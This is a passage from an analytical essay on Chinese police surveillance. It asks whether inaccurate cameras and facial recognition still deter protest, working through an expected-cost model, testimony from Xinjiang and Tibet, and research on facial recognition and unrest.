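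The case for suicide alerts is also strong, at least in principle, because a false alarm on a bridge does little harm. No published figures show how often an alert has saved a life. The effect on the person would depend largely on who arrives and whether the police keep the alert on file. If they do, it could lead them to class someone who has been through a crisis as a key person.

The police ministry groups safety with politics. According to China Daily's *More Effective Governance*, it held a press conference on 10 January 2025 about its achievements in protecting "national political security and social stability". Under that heading, the ministry could count both fewer robberies and fewer protests as successes, though a resident might welcome only the drop in robberies.

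### Does surveillance deter people even when it is inaccurate?

If Alison Sile Chen-Zhao is right that people only need to believe they are being watched, doubts about false alarms matter less to the police than they would to an engineer.

Her argument depends on what people think will happen to them. Suppose a factory worker expects to gain B from joining a protest, and that punishment would cost C. He believes that the chance of punishment is p if he protests and q if he stays at home. On a simple calculation, he stays at home if:

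(p − q) × C > B

Suppose a worker hopes to recover 4,000 yuan in wages by protesting and would lose 20,000 if the police punished him. If he thinks his chance of being punished is 30% if he protests and 1% if he doesn't, protesting adds 0.29 × 20,000 = 5,800 yuan to his expected losses. That is more than he hopes to recover, so he stays at home. He would do so even if the cameras couldn't really identify 30% of protesters, as long as he thought they could.

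False alarms weaken the deterrent. If the police also harass so many innocent people that he puts q at 15%, protesting adds only 0.15 × 20,000 = 3,000 yuan to his expected cost, and he might as well protest. Inaccurate surveillance can therefore still deter protest, but it works less well once people notice that keeping out of trouble doesn't protect them. They may also avoid anything that could conceivably attract attention, including legal activities.

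This is roughly what happened to Alim. After a second alarm at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home and stopped going to internet cafés to play video games with a friend. Many people from Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or online. HRIC reports that many Tibetans stopped all online activity after police arrested 97 people in 2025 over livestreams and videos in Tibetan. These accounts support Chen-Zhao's claim that fear changes behaviour. But they come from places where the police detained large numbers of people, so they don't show that cameras would have the same effect without the arrests.

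Beraja and colleagues found that conditions favourable to unrest led to a smaller rise in unrest where police had more facial recognition. Deterrence could also explain this, but so could faster policing. In their study, cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. If feeling watched were enough to deter people, ordinary cameras should have had some effect, unless people had already learned to ignore them.

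The Yangs have no doubt that they are being watched, but they keep setting out for Beijing. Men at the station usually stop them, rather than fear of a camera. In the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022, people gathered in cities full of cameras, perhaps because they were angry enough to accept the risk (a higher B in the formula) or because there seemed to be safety in numbers (a lower p).

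Violent attackers are even harder to deter. The threat of punishment means little to a man who expects to die or doesn't care about being caught, and neither the driver in Zhuhai nor the student in Wuxi seems to have planned an escape. HRIC mentions a knife attack in Shenyang in April 2026 that killed several people and brought no official statement. Such attacks show that deterrence fails with some of the people whom predictive policing is supposed to stop, but they don't disprove it in general, since nobody can count the attacks that fear prevented.

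To test the argument properly, researchers would need to separate what people believe about the cameras from what the cameras can do, which the current upgrade might make possible. If a town replaces only the servers, the street looks the same, so any immediate change in behaviour is unlikely to come from fear of the new software. Any early change can't come from the system's accuracy if officials announce it before it works. Comparing the two kinds of town would require installation dates and reliable records of protests and crimes, which the police have not published.
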